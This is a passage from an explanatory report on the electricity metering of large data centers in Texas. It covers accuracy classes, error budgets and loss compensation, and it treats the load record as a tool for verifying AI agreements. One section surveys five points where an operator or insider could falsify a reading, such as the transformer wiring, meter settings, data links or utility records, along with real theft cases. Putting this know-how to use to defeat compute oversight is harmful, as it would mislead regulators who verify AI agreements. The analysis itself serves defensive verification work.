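# Can a data-center operator falsify its metered electricity use? The integrity of utility revenue metering

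## How is a data center's electricity use measured, and who owns the meter?

Electric utilities, the companies that own the wires, bill large customers such as data-center operators based on readings from revenue meters. A data center's revenue meter measures power at or near the delivery point, where electricity passes from the utility's network into the data center's own. The readings also go to a grid operator, which runs the regional power system and its market and uses them to settle accounts between the companies that generate electricity and the companies that sell it. In most of Texas, the grid operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which publishes detailed metering rules.

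These readings interest people who want to oversee AI development because large-scale computing is hard to do without a lot of power. A regulator or treaty body with no access to a building could still learn from its load record that it draws 200 MW day and night, which is why energy monitoring turns up in proposals for verifying AI agreements. Utilities already collect this record for billing. Inferring what the chips are doing from their power use is a separate and harder problem, but any such inference can't be more reliable than the measurement it relies on.

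### From the transmission line to the meter

Suppose a data center takes 200 MW from a 138 kV transmission line, a voltage used by Houston's utility, CenterPoint Energy. CenterPoint's *Specification for Customer-Owned Substation Design* (2026) gives the two voltages that matter for metering: 138 kV between any two of the three conductors, and 79.7 kV between any one conductor and ground. The power in a balanced three-phase line is √3 × voltage × current × power factor. A power factor below 1 means some of the current flows back and forth between the grid and the site's equipment without delivering energy. With a power factor of 0.98, the current in each conductor is 200,000,000 ÷ (1.732 × 138,000 × 0.98), or about 854 amperes.

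An ordinary meter can't take that current or voltage. A house meter carries the customer's whole current, but utilities stop using that arrangement at fairly low currents. PEC (2021), a Texas electric cooperative, switches to current transformers once a service exceeds 400 amperes. Current transformers (CTs) and voltage transformers (VTs) are the two kinds of instrument transformer, which scale a high current or voltage down to a level a meter can read. The CT is connected in series with the load. *Metering 101* (Lawton, 2024), a training deck from a metering equipment vendor, explains the usual labelling, in which a 1,200:5 CT sends 5 amperes to the meter when 1,200 amperes flow in the line. The VT is connected across the circuit, here from each conductor to ground. Both must preserve the timing of the wave as well as its size, because the meter calculates power by multiplying voltage and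 current moment by moment.

With 1,200:5 CTs, the 854 amperes become 3.56 amperes. With VTs of ratio 1,200:1, the 79.7 kV becomes about 66.4 volts, close to the 69-volt secondary that ERCOT (2026) lists as typical in the operating guide for the meters it reads itself. There is one CT and one VT per conductor, so the meter has three measuring elements, each with 66.4 × 3.56 × 0.98, or about 231 watts. Together they make about 694 W, less than a toaster uses. (The meter doesn't consume this power. It is the product of the small voltages and currents on the meter's terminals.)

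Some circuits need only two elements. Lawton cites a theorem, which the French engineer André Blondel presented in 1893, that measuring the power flowing through N wires takes N − 1 elements if all voltages are measured relative to one of the wires. A three-wire circuit with no path to ground can therefore be metered with two CTs, and ERCOT allows this under conditions that the utility must keep verifying.

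The small wires between the instrument transformers and the meter run through a test switch. It lets a technician isolate the meter from the live circuit and feed it a known voltage and current to see whether it reads them correctly. ERCOT requires test switches in these circuits and wiring that lets a technician remove one meter without disturbing the others. A modern solid-state meter filters the incoming signals and converts them to digital values. A microprocessor then does the calculations and sends the result to a display, a communication port and a pulse output.

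The meter's reading still corresponds to a 694-watt load. Multiplying it by both transformer ratios gives the real load. The current transformer's ratio is 1,200 ÷ 5 = 240 and the voltage transformer's is 1,200, so the multiplier is 240 × 1,200 = 288,000, and the real load is 694.4 W × 288,000 = 200 MW. ERCOT's guide includes a worked example of the same steps for a smaller site, with ratios of 120 and 60 and 3,600 watts at the meter, which gives 25.92 million volt-amperes on the line. For the meters that ERCOT reads, the utility must also provide a calculation sheet with the formula and all the values behind its multiplier.

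With a multiplier that large, each watt at the meter represents 288 kW at the site, so even small errors in the low-voltage wiring matter. Standards set error limits for each device, called accuracy classes, which normally keep these errors small. The multiplier itself can also be wrong, because a person derives it from nameplates and enters it in a record. If the entry is wrong, the final figure is wrong by the same proportion, however accurate the hardware is.

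The example also simplifies by treating the site as a single metering point. A campus of this size may well have several, with their readings added together. The meter also need not be exactly at the delivery point. CenterPoint Energy's *Specification for Customer 138 kV Substation Design* (2005) allowed the metering transformers on either the 138 kV side or the low-voltage side of the customer's power transformer. On the low-voltage side, the meter does not record the energy that the power transformer loses as heat, so the utility corrects for it with loss compensation, which it normally programs into the meter.

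In ERCOT's worked example, which has a 12 MVA transformer at the end of about seven miles of line, the load-dependent part of the loss correction is roughly 2%. The same percentage at a 200 MW site would be 4 MW. The correction is calculated from the line's resistance and the transformer's test data, and the owner of any equipment between the meter and the billing point has to supply the data for it. So where a utility meters a data center on the low-voltage side of the transformer, the operator supplies some of the data behind the reading, though usually in the form of a manufacturer's test report.

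### From the meter to the grid operator

The meter records interval data, the energy used in each short period, because a large customer's bill can't be calculated from a running total alone. In ERCOT, each interval lasts 15 minutes and ends on the quarter hour. The 200 MW site uses 50 MWh per interval, or 4,800 MWh over a day's 96 intervals.

Many recorders store this as a count of pulses, each worth a fixed amount of energy. If a pulse stands for 20 kWh, for example, the site produces 2,500 pulses per interval, well within the 4,000 that ERCOT wants its polled meters to be able to hold. The record doesn't show how the load varied within an interval. A site that draws 300 MW for five minutes and 150 MW for the next ten also uses 50 MWh, so its record for that quarter hour is the same as that of a steady 200 MW load. New recorders must be able to work in five-minute intervals, but settlement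 uses the 15-minute figures.

The data can then reach ERCOT by either of two routes, both described in its metering protocols (ERCOT, 2025). For a customer that only buys power, the usual route is the utility-read meter. The utility retrieves the interval readings and stores them in its own database. It then runs validation, the tests that raw readings must pass before anyone uses them for billing or settlement, estimates any missing readings, and submits the result to ERCOT's Meter Data Acquisition System. ERCOT does not repeat the tests. The utility must submit data at least monthly, so an overseer who relied on this data alone might be looking at last month's electricity use. If nothing has arrived for an account in 38 days, ERCOT reports the gap and the utility has two business days to fill it.

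ERCOT's own system contacts an ERCOT-polled meter directly, typically once a day, and collects the raw interval readings, which ERCOT then validates. The utility still installs, programs and maintains the meter, but the readings don't pass through its database before reaching ERCOT. Many of these sites, including generators and points where power flows in both directions, also have a backup meter of the same quality at the same metering point. A polled meter's clock may drift from the national time standard by up to 1% of an interval, or nine seconds, compared with 45 seconds for a utility-read meter.

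ERCOT polls the meters of generators connected to its transmission grid, generation that delivers 10 MW or more, batteries that buy wholesale power to charge, and the ties to neighboring grids. A data center that only consumes power has an ordinary utility-read meter, even if it uses 200 MW. It can choose to have a polled meter if it registers as a Load Resource of at least 10 MW, meaning a customer that offers to adjust its demand as a service to the grid. It may also be behind a polled meter if it shares a connection with a power plant. A revision that the April 2025 protocols list as awaiting implementation would require a controllable load behind a generator's connection to have its own polled meter, separate from everything else on the site.

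A large site may also appear in ERCOT's records as several customers. The protocols let a retail customer with more than 1 MW split its metered consumption into as many as four accounts, each of which can buy from a different retailer. The customer or its retailer provides a programmable device, subject to the utility's approval, that divides the master meter's signal. The utility has to check that the parts add up to the master reading, but ERCOT receives only the parts. Someone searching ERCOT's settlement data for a 200 MW load could therefore find four 50 MW loads, and would need the utility to identify them as one site.

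### Who owns and controls the equipment

The Texas rules call the utility a transmission or distribution service provider. The protocols make it responsible for installing, controlling and maintaining the whole settlement metering facility, including meters, recorders, instrument transformers and wiring. The utility also pays for the facility, apart from extras that someone else requests. Only these utilities may supply settlement meter data to ERCOT, so a data-center operator has no way to submit its own consumption figures.

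The utility's measuring equipment normally sits on the operator's land, inside a substation that the operator's contractors built. In Houston, a customer that takes power at 138 kV must provide its own substation. CenterPoint Energy furnishes the metering CTs and VTs when it meters at that voltage, but the customer designs and builds the stands and foundations that hold them. Under the 2005 edition of the specification, the utility also furnished the metering cabinets, while the customer installed them in a climate-controlled building and connected the instrument transformers as the utility prescribed. CenterPoint requires access at any hour, but it relies on seals, passwords and inspections when its staff are not there.

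Under the Texas Public Utility Commission's rule *Competitive Metering Services*, in the text effective from May 2007, a commercial or industrial customer may choose who owns its meter, including the customer itself. The April 2025 protocols still refer to the rule. On its face, the rule would let a data center operator own the meter that determines its bill.

This option would give an operator little control over the metering, though. The meter must be a type on ERCOT's approved list. Only the utility holds the programming password that can alter billing data, and it installs a temporary replacement if the meter fails an accuracy standard. ERCOT excludes the meters it polls from the scheme. The rule also has no provision for instrument transformers, which remain with the utility under the protocols.

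In another exception, Austin Energy's *Metering & Transformers* requires the customer to supply the current transformers in some cases where the utility meters the service at the transformer. The customer then buys the equipment that scales down the current for the meter, which arguably matters more than who owns the meter. ERCOT's protocols also cover power plant owners who own part of the metering equipment at their sites, and require them to maintain it.

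The owner of a battery storage site may calculate the site's auxiliary consumption from its own internal sensors if the site's design makes it infeasible to meter that consumption separately from the charging energy. The utility's meter stores the calculated value alongside the energy it measures. ERCOT must approve the method, a company officer must attest to it every year, and an independent engineer must confirm that it does not understate the load.

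Great Britain separates the roles further. The local network company often has nothing to do with a large business customer's meter. A specialist metering company installs and maintains it, another agent retrieves the half-hourly readings, and the customer can choose the metering company and pay it directly. These firms must qualify under the industry's codes. But Britain lacks the Texan arrangement, in which the wires company controls the measuring chain and has no commercial reason to please the customer over its meter. Anyone using British readings as evidence would therefore have to check who hired each firm.

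### The operator's own meters

Operators install their own meters, called submeters, downstream of the revenue meter. Submeters sit on feeders, cooling plant, backup power units and rows of server racks, and a building management system collects their readings along with temperatures and alarms. They are more informative for AI oversight because the revenue meter gives one total for everything that crosses the delivery point. It can't separate the servers from the chillers, or one hall from another, and it doesn't count as consumption any power the operator generates on its own side (behind-the-meter generation).

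Submeters can do all of that, but the operator chooses and installs them, decides whether to calibrate them, and keeps the data. Utilities don't bill from them. They are useful to an outsider mainly as a check on the revenue meter's total. On a site that generates no power of its own, the submeter readings should add up to somewhat less than the revenue meter's figure, because of losses and small unmetered loads. If they add up to more, either a meter is wrong or the site has a power source that the revenue meter misses.

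The comparison is useful only if the two sets of readings are independent. CenterPoint Energy's *Specification for Remote Telemetry of Interconnections* provides some independence, since under it the utility does not share real-time data from revenue meters or ERCOT-polled meters with the customer through its telemetry unit or a direct connection. But Texas customers own their meter data under the competitive metering rule, and utilities sometimes give a customer a feed of the revenue meter's pulses. Lawton lists such feeds among the things a technician should check on a site visit. If an operator uses those pulses to calculate the site total in its building management system, the total will match the utility's figure even if that figure is wrong.

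## How accurate is a revenue meter reading when nobody interferes with it?

A revenue meter at a large data center normally reads within about 1% of the true load. Most of the error comes from the instrument transformers rather than the meter, and it changes little from month to month. But a single wiring fault or wrong entry in the utility's records can lower the reading by a third or more, and the utility that finds it may not know at first whether it was an accident.

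### Accuracy classes

An accuracy class is the largest error, in percent, that a standard allows a device under stated conditions. In the United States, the classes for meters come from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 allow errors of up to ±0.1%, ±0.2% and ±0.5% of the true value at full load. These classes used to have their own standard, C12.20. *American National Standard for Electric Meters* (2022), published by the manufacturers' association NEMA, merged it into C12.1, the general code for electricity metering, but ERCOT's rules still cite C12.20.

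IEEE (2016), the electrical engineers' professional body, sets the accuracy classes for instrument transformers in a separate standard, C57.13. ANSI also has a standard for them, C12.11, but it stops at 69 kV, half the example site's 138 kV, according to a list from TESCO (2025), a metering equipment vendor.

A transformer's class limits a combination of two errors. The output can be slightly too large or small for the ratio on the nameplate (ratio error) or slightly out of step with the wave on the line (timing error). According to Continental Control Systems' *CT Accuracy Standards*, the IEEE limits allow for a load with a power factor of 0.6, where timing error matters a lot. A shift of a sixth of a degree changes the measured power by about 0.39% at a power factor of 0.6 but by only 0.06% at the example site's 0.98, so ratio error is nearly all that matters at a site like that.

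Most countries outside North America use standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work in much the same way. IEC 62053-22 covers the most accurate meters. The IEC 61869 series covers instrument transformers, whose usual accuracy classes are 0.2 and 0.5 rather than 0.15 and 0.3. Canada's regulator uses a national version of the IEC 61869 series in ISED's *Specifications for the approval of measuring instrument transformers*.

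In Texas, ERCOT's *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) requires class 0.2 meters. The meters must be calibrated to within 0.15% at full test current and at 10% of that current, and to within 0.3% at a power factor of 0.5. Current and voltage transformers must be class 0.3, with class 0.15 as an option.

These figures apply only to meters that ERCOT polls. The accuracy of a data center's utility-read meter depends on other rules and on the utility's own practice, which may be looser. Hardy (2020) noted in *EEI ANSI Standards Update Fall 2020* that many utilities had historically used a 2% threshold in field tests of all meters, regardless of class. For a 200 MW load, 2% is 4 MW. A newer ANSI technical paper, C12.29, bases the field tolerance on the meter's class instead.

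### Low current and burden

A current transformer is an iron core with two windings. Ideally, the 1,200:5 transformer at the example site would send the meter exactly 1/240 of the line current. But some of the line current magnetizes the core and never appears in the output. Manufacturers can compensate for the average effect, but not for its variation. As the line current falls, the magnetizing current falls proportionally less, because weakly magnetized iron responds less to each extra ampere, so the missing part becomes a larger share of the total.

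The standards allow larger errors at low current. A class 1.2 transformer from Continental Control Systems may be off by 1.2% at its rated current and by 2.4% at a tenth of it. If the limit doubled in the same way for a class 0.3 transformer, it would be 0.6% at a tenth of rated current. The UK government's *Private Network Agreement Annex 7* (2017), a contract document, sets limits for the overall measurement on circuits above 100 MVA. At a power factor of 1, it allows an error of 0.5% between 10% and 120% of rated current, 0.7% between 5% and 10%, and 1.5% between 1% and 5%.

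The example site draws 854 amperes, 71% of the transformers' rating, which is well inside the accurate range. If the operator had opened only the first building and drew 10 MW, the current would be about 43 amperes, less than 4% of the rating, and the British limits would allow an error of 1.5%. At that load a 1.5% error is only 0.15 MW, whereas a 0.5% error at the full 200 MW is 1 MW. The utility can also plan for some growth without oversizing the transformers, because ERCOT's standard rating factor of 1.5 means that a 1,200:5 unit can carry 1,800 amperes continuously, or about 420 MW at this site.

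Readings could be less accurate at sites that share a connection with an old power plant. ERCOT lets some metering points that were in service in October 2000 keep transformers sized for the plant's exports, even if the site's small draw when the plant is off falls outside the range over which the transformers' accuracy has been demonstrated.

Burden increases the error in a similar way. It is the electrical load that the wiring and meters place on the transformer, and ISED's *S-E-07* (2016) expresses it in ohms or volt-amperes. By Ohm's law, pushing 3.56 amperes through half an ohm takes 1.8 volts, and through one ohm takes 3.6 volts. The core needs more magnetizing to produce the higher voltage, and this takes more of the line current. A corroded terminal or an extra device on the circuit adds burden and tends to make the meter read low.

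In ERCOT's annual tests, a technician therefore adds a known burden to check that the transformer still has capacity to spare, although ERCOT may waive this step if the utility gives written reasons. ERCOT also bars protective relays from the metering circuit. If a utility connects the transformers of two feeders to one meter, each transformer must handle twice the burden of the shared wiring, and ERCOT recommends against this arrangement.

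The wires between the voltage transformer and the meter can cause more error than the transformer. ERCOT allows them to lose up to 0.3 volts, which on a 66.4-volt circuit is 0.45%, more than the transformer's class 0.3 limit. The actual loss should usually be much smaller because a modern meter draws very little current, but a site at the limit would comply.

### The error budget for a 200 MW site

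If the example site's meter and both sets of transformers err by their full ERCOT allowance in the same direction, the total error is 0.2% + 0.3% + 0.3% = 0.8%. That is 1.6 MW, or about 14 GWh over a year in which the site uses 1,752 GWh.

It would be bad luck for all three to be at their limits and in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

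√(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.47%, or about 0.9 MW

With the optional class 0.15 transformers, the worst case falls to 0.5% (1 MW) and the independent figure to 0.29% (0.6 MW).

Even 0.47% may be a little high. The site has three current transformers and three voltage transformers, each measuring one phase. If their errors are also independent, they partly cancel, and the total comes to about 0.32%. But three transformers of the same model could well share a bias, which would not cancel. The British contract's 0.5% limit for the whole chain suggests that a total near 0.32% is achievable in practice. These totals exclude voltage lost in the wiring, which would add as much as 0.45%, and any error in loss compensation.

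An operator who somehow took 1 MW off a 200 MW site's reading could therefore still have a meter within its allowed error, and nobody could prove from the reading alone that it was false. That is half a percent of the site's load, which is too small to matter to an overseer trying to tell a 200 MW site from a 150 MW one.

The budget also overstates the uncertainty about changes over time. A transformer's error depends mostly on its core, its windings and its burden, which normally stay the same from day to day. If it reads 0.2% low this month, it should read about 0.2% low next month at a similar load. A sudden shift of 0.5% is therefore more suspicious than a constant error of the same size.

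Someone looking only at the load record would probably miss such a shift, because a data center's load can easily change by more than 1 MW for ordinary reasons. Detecting the shift requires another measurement of the same power. A second meter on the same transformers would reveal a change inside the first meter, but not a change in the transformers or in wiring the two meters share, because both readings would move together.

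### Loss compensation

Loss compensation, which a meter on the low-voltage side of the customer's power transformer needs, has to cover two kinds of loss in the transformer. Iron loss comes from magnetizing the core. It depends on the voltage and is there even when the load is zero. Copper loss comes mainly from the resistance of the windings and grows with the square of the current. Any line between the meter and the billing point adds another resistive loss. The power at the billing point is then roughly:

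metered power + iron loss × (V ÷ V_test)² + copper loss × (I ÷ I_rated)² + 3 × R × I_line²

V and I are the transformer's actual voltage and current, V_test and I_rated are the voltage and current at which the manufacturer measured the losses, R is the resistance of each line conductor in ohms, and I_line is the current in that conductor.

The 12 MVA transformer in ERCOT's worked example has an iron loss of 22.2 kW and a copper loss of 51.4 kW. At the transformer's rated load, the line carries about 63 amperes through a resistance of 4.357 ohms and loses 3 × 4.357 × 63², or about 52 kW. The three losses total roughly 125 kW, about 1% of the load. The earlier figure of roughly 2% applies at the reference current that engineers use to program the meter, which is more than twice the transformer's rated current. For a 200 MW site with similar losses, the correction at actual full load would be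 nearer 2 MW than 4 MW.

The meter stores the two kinds of loss as percentages of the reference load. When the current is a fraction f of the reference current, the correction is:

f × copper percentage + iron percentage ÷ f

ERCOT's example has a copper percentage (including the line) of about 2.0 and an iron percentage of 0.078, so at half the reference current the correction should be about 1.16%. The printed sheet has 1.179%, which matches the formula only without the series reactor, a coil that the example includes. On 200 MW the difference is about 40 kW, which hardly matters. But if an error like this can go unnoticed in a grid operator's published example, larger ones can go unnoticed in a utility's own spreadsheets.

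The direction of the correction matters more. Correcting for equipment on the customer's side of the billing point raises the recorded load, and correcting for the utility's equipment lowers it. If a utility subtracts a 1% correction that it should have added, the reading is 2% low, or 4 MW at the example site.

The loss data an operator supplies for its own transformer come from the manufacturer's test report or from a test by a utility or an independent company. The operator would gain little by changing them, since understating every loss by a tenth would lower the reading by only 0.1%, or 0.2 MW.

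Mistakes in loss compensation can last a long time. Lawton (2024), in *Site Analysis and Testing for Transformer Rated Service*, warns that the correction is usually such a small part of the total that a utility's routine high/low checks won't catch an error in it, and that billing adjustments can easily reach the million-dollar range. At the example site, leaving out a 1% correction for a year would miss 17.5 GWh, worth about $880,000 at an illustrative price of $50 per MWh.

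### Clocks, harmonics and fast load swings

A clock error moves energy from one interval to another without changing the total. Suppose the site's load rises from 100 MW to 200 MW exactly on the quarter hour. If the meter's clock is 45 seconds out, the most that ERCOT allows for a utility-read meter, 1.25 MWh lands in the wrong interval. That is 2.5% of the 50 MWh the site uses in 15 minutes at 200 MW. At the 9-second limit for polled meters, the misplaced energy is 0.25 MWh. A polled meter's clock may drift by as much as two minutes a week when it isn't following the grid's frequency, so ERCOT has to reset it remotely. These errors barely affect the bill for a steady load. But anyone comparing the revenue record with the operator's own logs interval by interval should align the clocks first, or they will find false discrepancies.

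Counting energy in pulses has a similar effect. With 20 kWh pulses, the rounding error is at most 0.04% of a 50 MWh interval, and the remainder carries over to the next interval.

Data centers contain a great deal of power electronics, which can draw current in a distorted wave. The distortion consists of harmonics, which are extra components at multiples of the grid frequency. PowerPulse's *NEMA Publishes Revised ANSI Standard for Electricity Meters* reports that the 2015 edition of C12.20 added tests with harmonic waveforms to ensure accuracy with distorted loads. NEMA carried six harmonic tests over into C12.1 in 2022, and ERCOT requires that harmonics cause no error or loss of data in the meters it polls. A recent meter design should therefore handle distorted current well. However, these tests don't cover the transformers that feed the meters, and a meter design that predates the 2015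 edition may never have undergone them.

AI training can also make a site's power rise and fall within seconds. A load that moves between 100 MW and 200 MW keeps the current between 36% and 71% of the example transformers' rating, where the error limits are tight, so the size of these swings is not a problem in itself. The accuracy classes don't establish whether the speed of the swings affects accuracy, because they state limits at fixed currents.

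### Honest errors that look like tampering

The largest unintentional errors come from wiring and records. Lawton lists faults that a technician should look for on a site visit, including broken wires, transformers mounted backwards, crossed phases and the wrong setting on a dual-ratio current transformer. The table shows how some of these faults affect the reading when the actual load is a balanced 200 MW, with the error-budget figure for comparison.

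| Honest error | Meter shows | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Meter and transformers all at their limits, reading low | 198.4 MW | 0.8% |
| A 1% loss compensation left out | 198 MW | 1% |
| 1,200:5 current transformer recorded as 1,000:5 | 167 MW | 17% |
| One phase lost, three-element meter | 133 MW | 33% |
| One phase lost, two-element meter | 100 MW | 50% |
| One of three current transformers backwards | 67 MW | 67% |
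| Two of three current transformers swapped between phases | about 0 | about 100% |

The last two are so large that someone should notice them quickly, at least if the utility knows roughly what the site ought to draw. A wrong ratio is harder to spot, because 167 MW is a believable load for a large data center. In Great Britain, Elexon's *Valid CT/VT Ratios* lists the ratios that companies' systems may accept. The list would catch a typing error that produced a ratio nobody makes, but not a mix-up between 1,000/5 and 1,200/5, because both are on it.

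If the three phases carry equal loads, a meter that loses one phase misses a third of the energy. In ERCOT's example of a failed current transformer, a generator that produces 30 MWh appears to produce 20 MWh. ERCOT multiplies the reading by 1.5 to correct it, after checking from test reports that the loads are equal. It may be harder to find out when the fault began. Polled meters must log an event when the voltage on a phase falls below a threshold of 75% to 85% of its normal value, so a broken wire in the voltage circuit leaves a dated record. ERCOT's list of required events has no matching entry for a lost current, so a failed current transformer may leave no such record.

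Most of these faults make the meter read low, as a cheating operator would want. Honest errors in the other direction also happen, for example when a record shows a ratio that is too high. They probably don't last as long, because an operator with its own submeters has reason to complain about an inflated bill. Lawton tells technicians to look for energy diversions "intentional and not" in the same visual inspection. Section 25.126 in Justia's *Texas Administrative Code*, which applies in areas where customers can choose their retailer, covers non-compliant meters and meter tampering together.

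The timing of an error helps only somewhat in telling accident from intent. A wire that breaks in service causes a sudden drop in the readings, and an investigator can ask who was in the substation that day. A wrong ratio entered when the site opened causes no drop, because the readings were never correct, and neither would a falsification that began on the first day. To find either of these, somebody has to compare the record with the equipment itself. For the sites it polls, ERCOT requires utilities to send legible photographs of the nameplates on newly installed instrument transformers, or an engineer's sealed statement if the nameplates are not visible.

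## Where could a reading be falsified, and what do known cases show?

Someone could make a data center's reading too low at any of five points between the transmission line and the utility's billing database. The high voltage makes one of these points very hard to use at a 200 MW site but gives little protection at the other four. The known cases involve much smaller customers, mostly homes, cryptocurrency miners and factories.

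### Five types of interference

People who study electricity theft usually divide it into tampering with the meter and bypassing it. *Utility detects tampering or theft at customer site* (McGrath, 2006), a planning document for the utility Southern California Edison, used these categories, and *Lightweight LSTM Model for Energy Theft Detection via Input Data Reduction* (Collier and Guha, 2025) still uses them. For a site metered through instrument transformers, "tampering" is too broad, because it covers interference with the transformers' signals, the meter's settings, the data link and the utility's records, and each kind requires different access and leaves different traces.

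If power bypasses the meter, the meter works correctly and the reading is short by exactly the diverted load. At a house, a thief only has to reach the supply cable ahead of the meter. In an appeal before the Delhi High Court in February 2026, the prosecution's case was that one man had tapped the supply like this and sold it on to 229 dwellings. At 138 kV, diverting 50 MW would take only about 213 amperes per conductor, but the conductors are bare, hang from steel structures and stay live unless the utility switches the line off. The bypass would be a small switchyard, visible to the utility's staff and probably in satellite images. Tapping a local distribution line instead wouldn't get an operator far, because such a line typically carries around 10 MW. Either way, the traces are the equipment itself and energy that the utility delivered but didn't bill. (On-site generation also lowers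 the reading, but it isn't tampering.)

Most houses have no instrument transformers, but at a large site someone could falsify the reading by interfering with the signals these transformers send to the meter. If the signal is a quarter too small, so is the reading. Hiding 50 MW at the example site would mean removing about 174 of the 694 watts at the meter's terminals. The access this takes hardly depends on the size of the site, since a steelworks and a 200 MW data center both send the meter a few amperes at low voltage. The transformers are out of reach while the line is live, but their wiring continues to a cabinet on the operator's land. The main obstacle there is the utility's seal, a numbered closure that shows whether someone has opened the cabinet. Interference there may leave a broken or substituted seal, a changed burden that a technician can measure, or an imbalance between phases.

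Someone could also change the meter's firmware or its settings, such as the ratio or loss compensation values, so that it records a false number from a correct signal. This takes access to the meter's port or network connection, and the password, which in Texas only the utility holds. The change may leave an entry in the meter's event log, settings that no longer match the utility's file, or a disagreement with a backup meter if the site has one. Changing the meter takes about the same work at a house as at a 200 MW site, but the result is far more conspicuous at the site. A house with a halved bill is one account among millions, while halving the example site's reading would take about $44 million a year off a single account, at the illustrative $50 per MWh.

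An attacker can leave the meter correct and alter its readings on their way to the utility, or from the utility to the grid operator. This requires access to the communications network or the computers at either end, and the keys that protect the link. The size of the load makes no difference. Unlike someone who changes a meter setting once, the attacker has to alter every delivery of data. The meter also stores the true values until it overwrites them and keeps a running total, so a technician who reads it on site can find the discrepancy.

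At the utility, someone could change the stored readings, the multiplier, or the account a meter belongs to. One wrong entry would cut the recorded use of a house or a data center by the same percentage, and deliberately making the wrong-ratio error described earlier would take 33 MW off the example site. Only a utility employee or contractor with permission to edit the billing system, or someone using their login, could do this. The evidence to check is the database's change history, transformer nameplates that don't match the record, and the raw readings in the meter.

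### Puerto Rico's smart meters

The largest reported case of altered settings comes from Puerto Rico. In 2009 a utility there asked the FBI to help investigate widespread theft that it thought was related to its new smart meters. In a May 2010 alert obtained by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2012), the FBI cited confidential sources and said it believed that utility employees and former employees of the meter's manufacturer were reprogramming meters for cash. They charged $300 to $1,000 for a house and about $3,000 for a business, and typically cut the bill by 50% to 75%. The meters were physically intact and kept reporting, so they appeared to work normally.

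The utility's spot check found that about 10% of meters had been altered, and the FBI estimated that losses could reach $400 million a year. Neither figure comes from a court, and if the utility mainly checked meters it already suspected, the true share was lower. The FBI didn't name the utility, but KrebsOnSecurity noted that only the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority was anywhere near large enough to lose that much.

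The prices suggest that the cost of altering a meter depends mostly on finding someone who knows how. Businesses paid three to ten times as much as households, but a large business could save far more than ten times as much as a household.

The people altering the meters had to be physically present. Tom Liston and Don Weber, analysts at the security consultancy InGuardians, said the frauds succeeded because many smart meters did little to protect the credentials needed to change their settings, with some storing them in unencrypted memory. The two had planned to demonstrate their own tools at a conference in 2012 but withdrew at the request of several vendors and utilities. Their findings are old and concern smart meters in general, so the meter at a large data center may well be better protected. But Liston noted that utilities expect to keep such equipment for 20 to 30 years, so some meters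 from that period could still be in service in the 2030s.

Southern California Edison's 2006 plans listed three kinds of tampering that a smart meter should detect by itself: removal of the meter, opening of its case, and voltage on the customer's side while the remote disconnect switch is open. The plans covered only customers below 200 kW. These alarms would not respond to a change in the wiring of external current transformers, or to someone reprogramming the meter with valid credentials.

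### Cryptocurrency miners

Among electricity thieves, cryptocurrency miners most resemble data-center operators. A mining farm is a building full of computers that run day and night, and electricity is its main running cost.

Malaysia has published the largest totals. Its deputy prime minister told parliament in November 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had lost RM5.14 billion since 2020 at 14,489 premises, mostly through illegal crypto mining (The Star, *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020*, 2025). DW reported an earlier total, up to August 2025, of more than $1 billion. These figures combine meter tampering, illegal connections and other unauthorized use, so they don't show how often anyone falsified a reading. Most of the cases were also not proven in court, since the authorities had opened only 77 investigation papers, about one for every 188 premises.

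The average loss is about RM355,000 (roughly $80,000) per premises. At $50 per MWh, the 200 MW example site uses that much electricity in eight hours. Malaysian police have raided suspected sites together with energy regulators and anti-graft authorities. Eng reports in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* that the utility has also built a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants.

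*The organizer of the mining farm "cheated" electricity for UAH 2.3 million*, from Ukraine's Office of the Attorney General, describes a more specific case of meter tampering. Prosecutors suspect a man in Zhytomyr of running a 90 kW mining farm from October 2024 to June 2025 with a device attached to the meter that could remotely stop it recording. The alleged theft of a little over 365,000 kWh is consistent with those figures, since 90 kW of equipment would use that much in about 169 days of continuous running. The example site would use the same amount in less than two hours.

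Some of the other cases involve power companies' own premises or staff. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it found almost 5,000 computers in a former warehouse of the regional utility in Vinnytsia, with meters that did not show the real consumption. It put the losses at 5 to 7 million hryvnias a month. In the Dnipropetrovsk region, the SBU said miners had connected to electrical substations and interfered with the metering, causing losses of at least 2 million hryvnias in three months. Both accounts are claims the SBU made at the time of its raids.

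Three Russian cases from 2025 come from Ultramining.com, a mining website that relays what the authorities say, so the details are less certain:

- In Omsk, according to *Illegal Crypto Mining Uncovered on Omsk Power Grid* (2025), the suspects include a power station's deputy technical director, and the damage exceeds 12 million roubles.
- In the Tyumen region, *Four Illegal Bitcoin Mining Farms Found in Tyumen Region* (2025) names a former head of a local power company as an organizer and gives losses of over $600,000.
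- In Norilsk, a report from the local energy provider led police to a man who had allegedly altered the meters at a rented facility. *Illegal Mining Scheme Stopped in Norilsk, $7.5M Damage* (2026) puts the cost at about $7.5 million.

If the Norilsk figure were all electricity at $50 per MWh, it would represent 150 GWh, as much as a 17 MW load uses in a year. That would make it by far the largest case of meter tampering here, but the price, duration and method behind the figure are unclear.

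Illegal mining can add up to a large load without any false readings. In Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*, the energy ministry reported stopping 34 illegally operating sites in three days, with a combined capacity of 202 MW. That is almost exactly the size of the example data center, but the average site was about 6 MW. Orda.kz's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* describes a scheme in which the power companies themselves were the suspects. Investigators say that companies in East Kazakhstan secretly sold miners electricity meant for households and public facilities for two years. (The report gives the amount as just over 50 MWh, which must be a mistake, since the example site uses that much in 15 minutes.)

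### Factories and steelworks

The best-documented industrial case is from India. In August 1999, officials of the Bihar State Electricity Board inspected J.M.D. Alloys, which melted steel in two induction furnaces under a contract for 4,850 kVA (roughly, kilowatts). They found a tampered seal on the terminal box of the instrument transformers. The board couldn't tell from the seal how much energy was missing, so it estimated the amount from other evidence. By its figures, furnaces of that capacity needed 7,200 kVA, including cooling and cranes, and should have used at least 1.62 GWh a month. The company had paid for an average of 0.924 GWh, 43% less. The board also relied on a feeder reading at a 33/11 kV substation.

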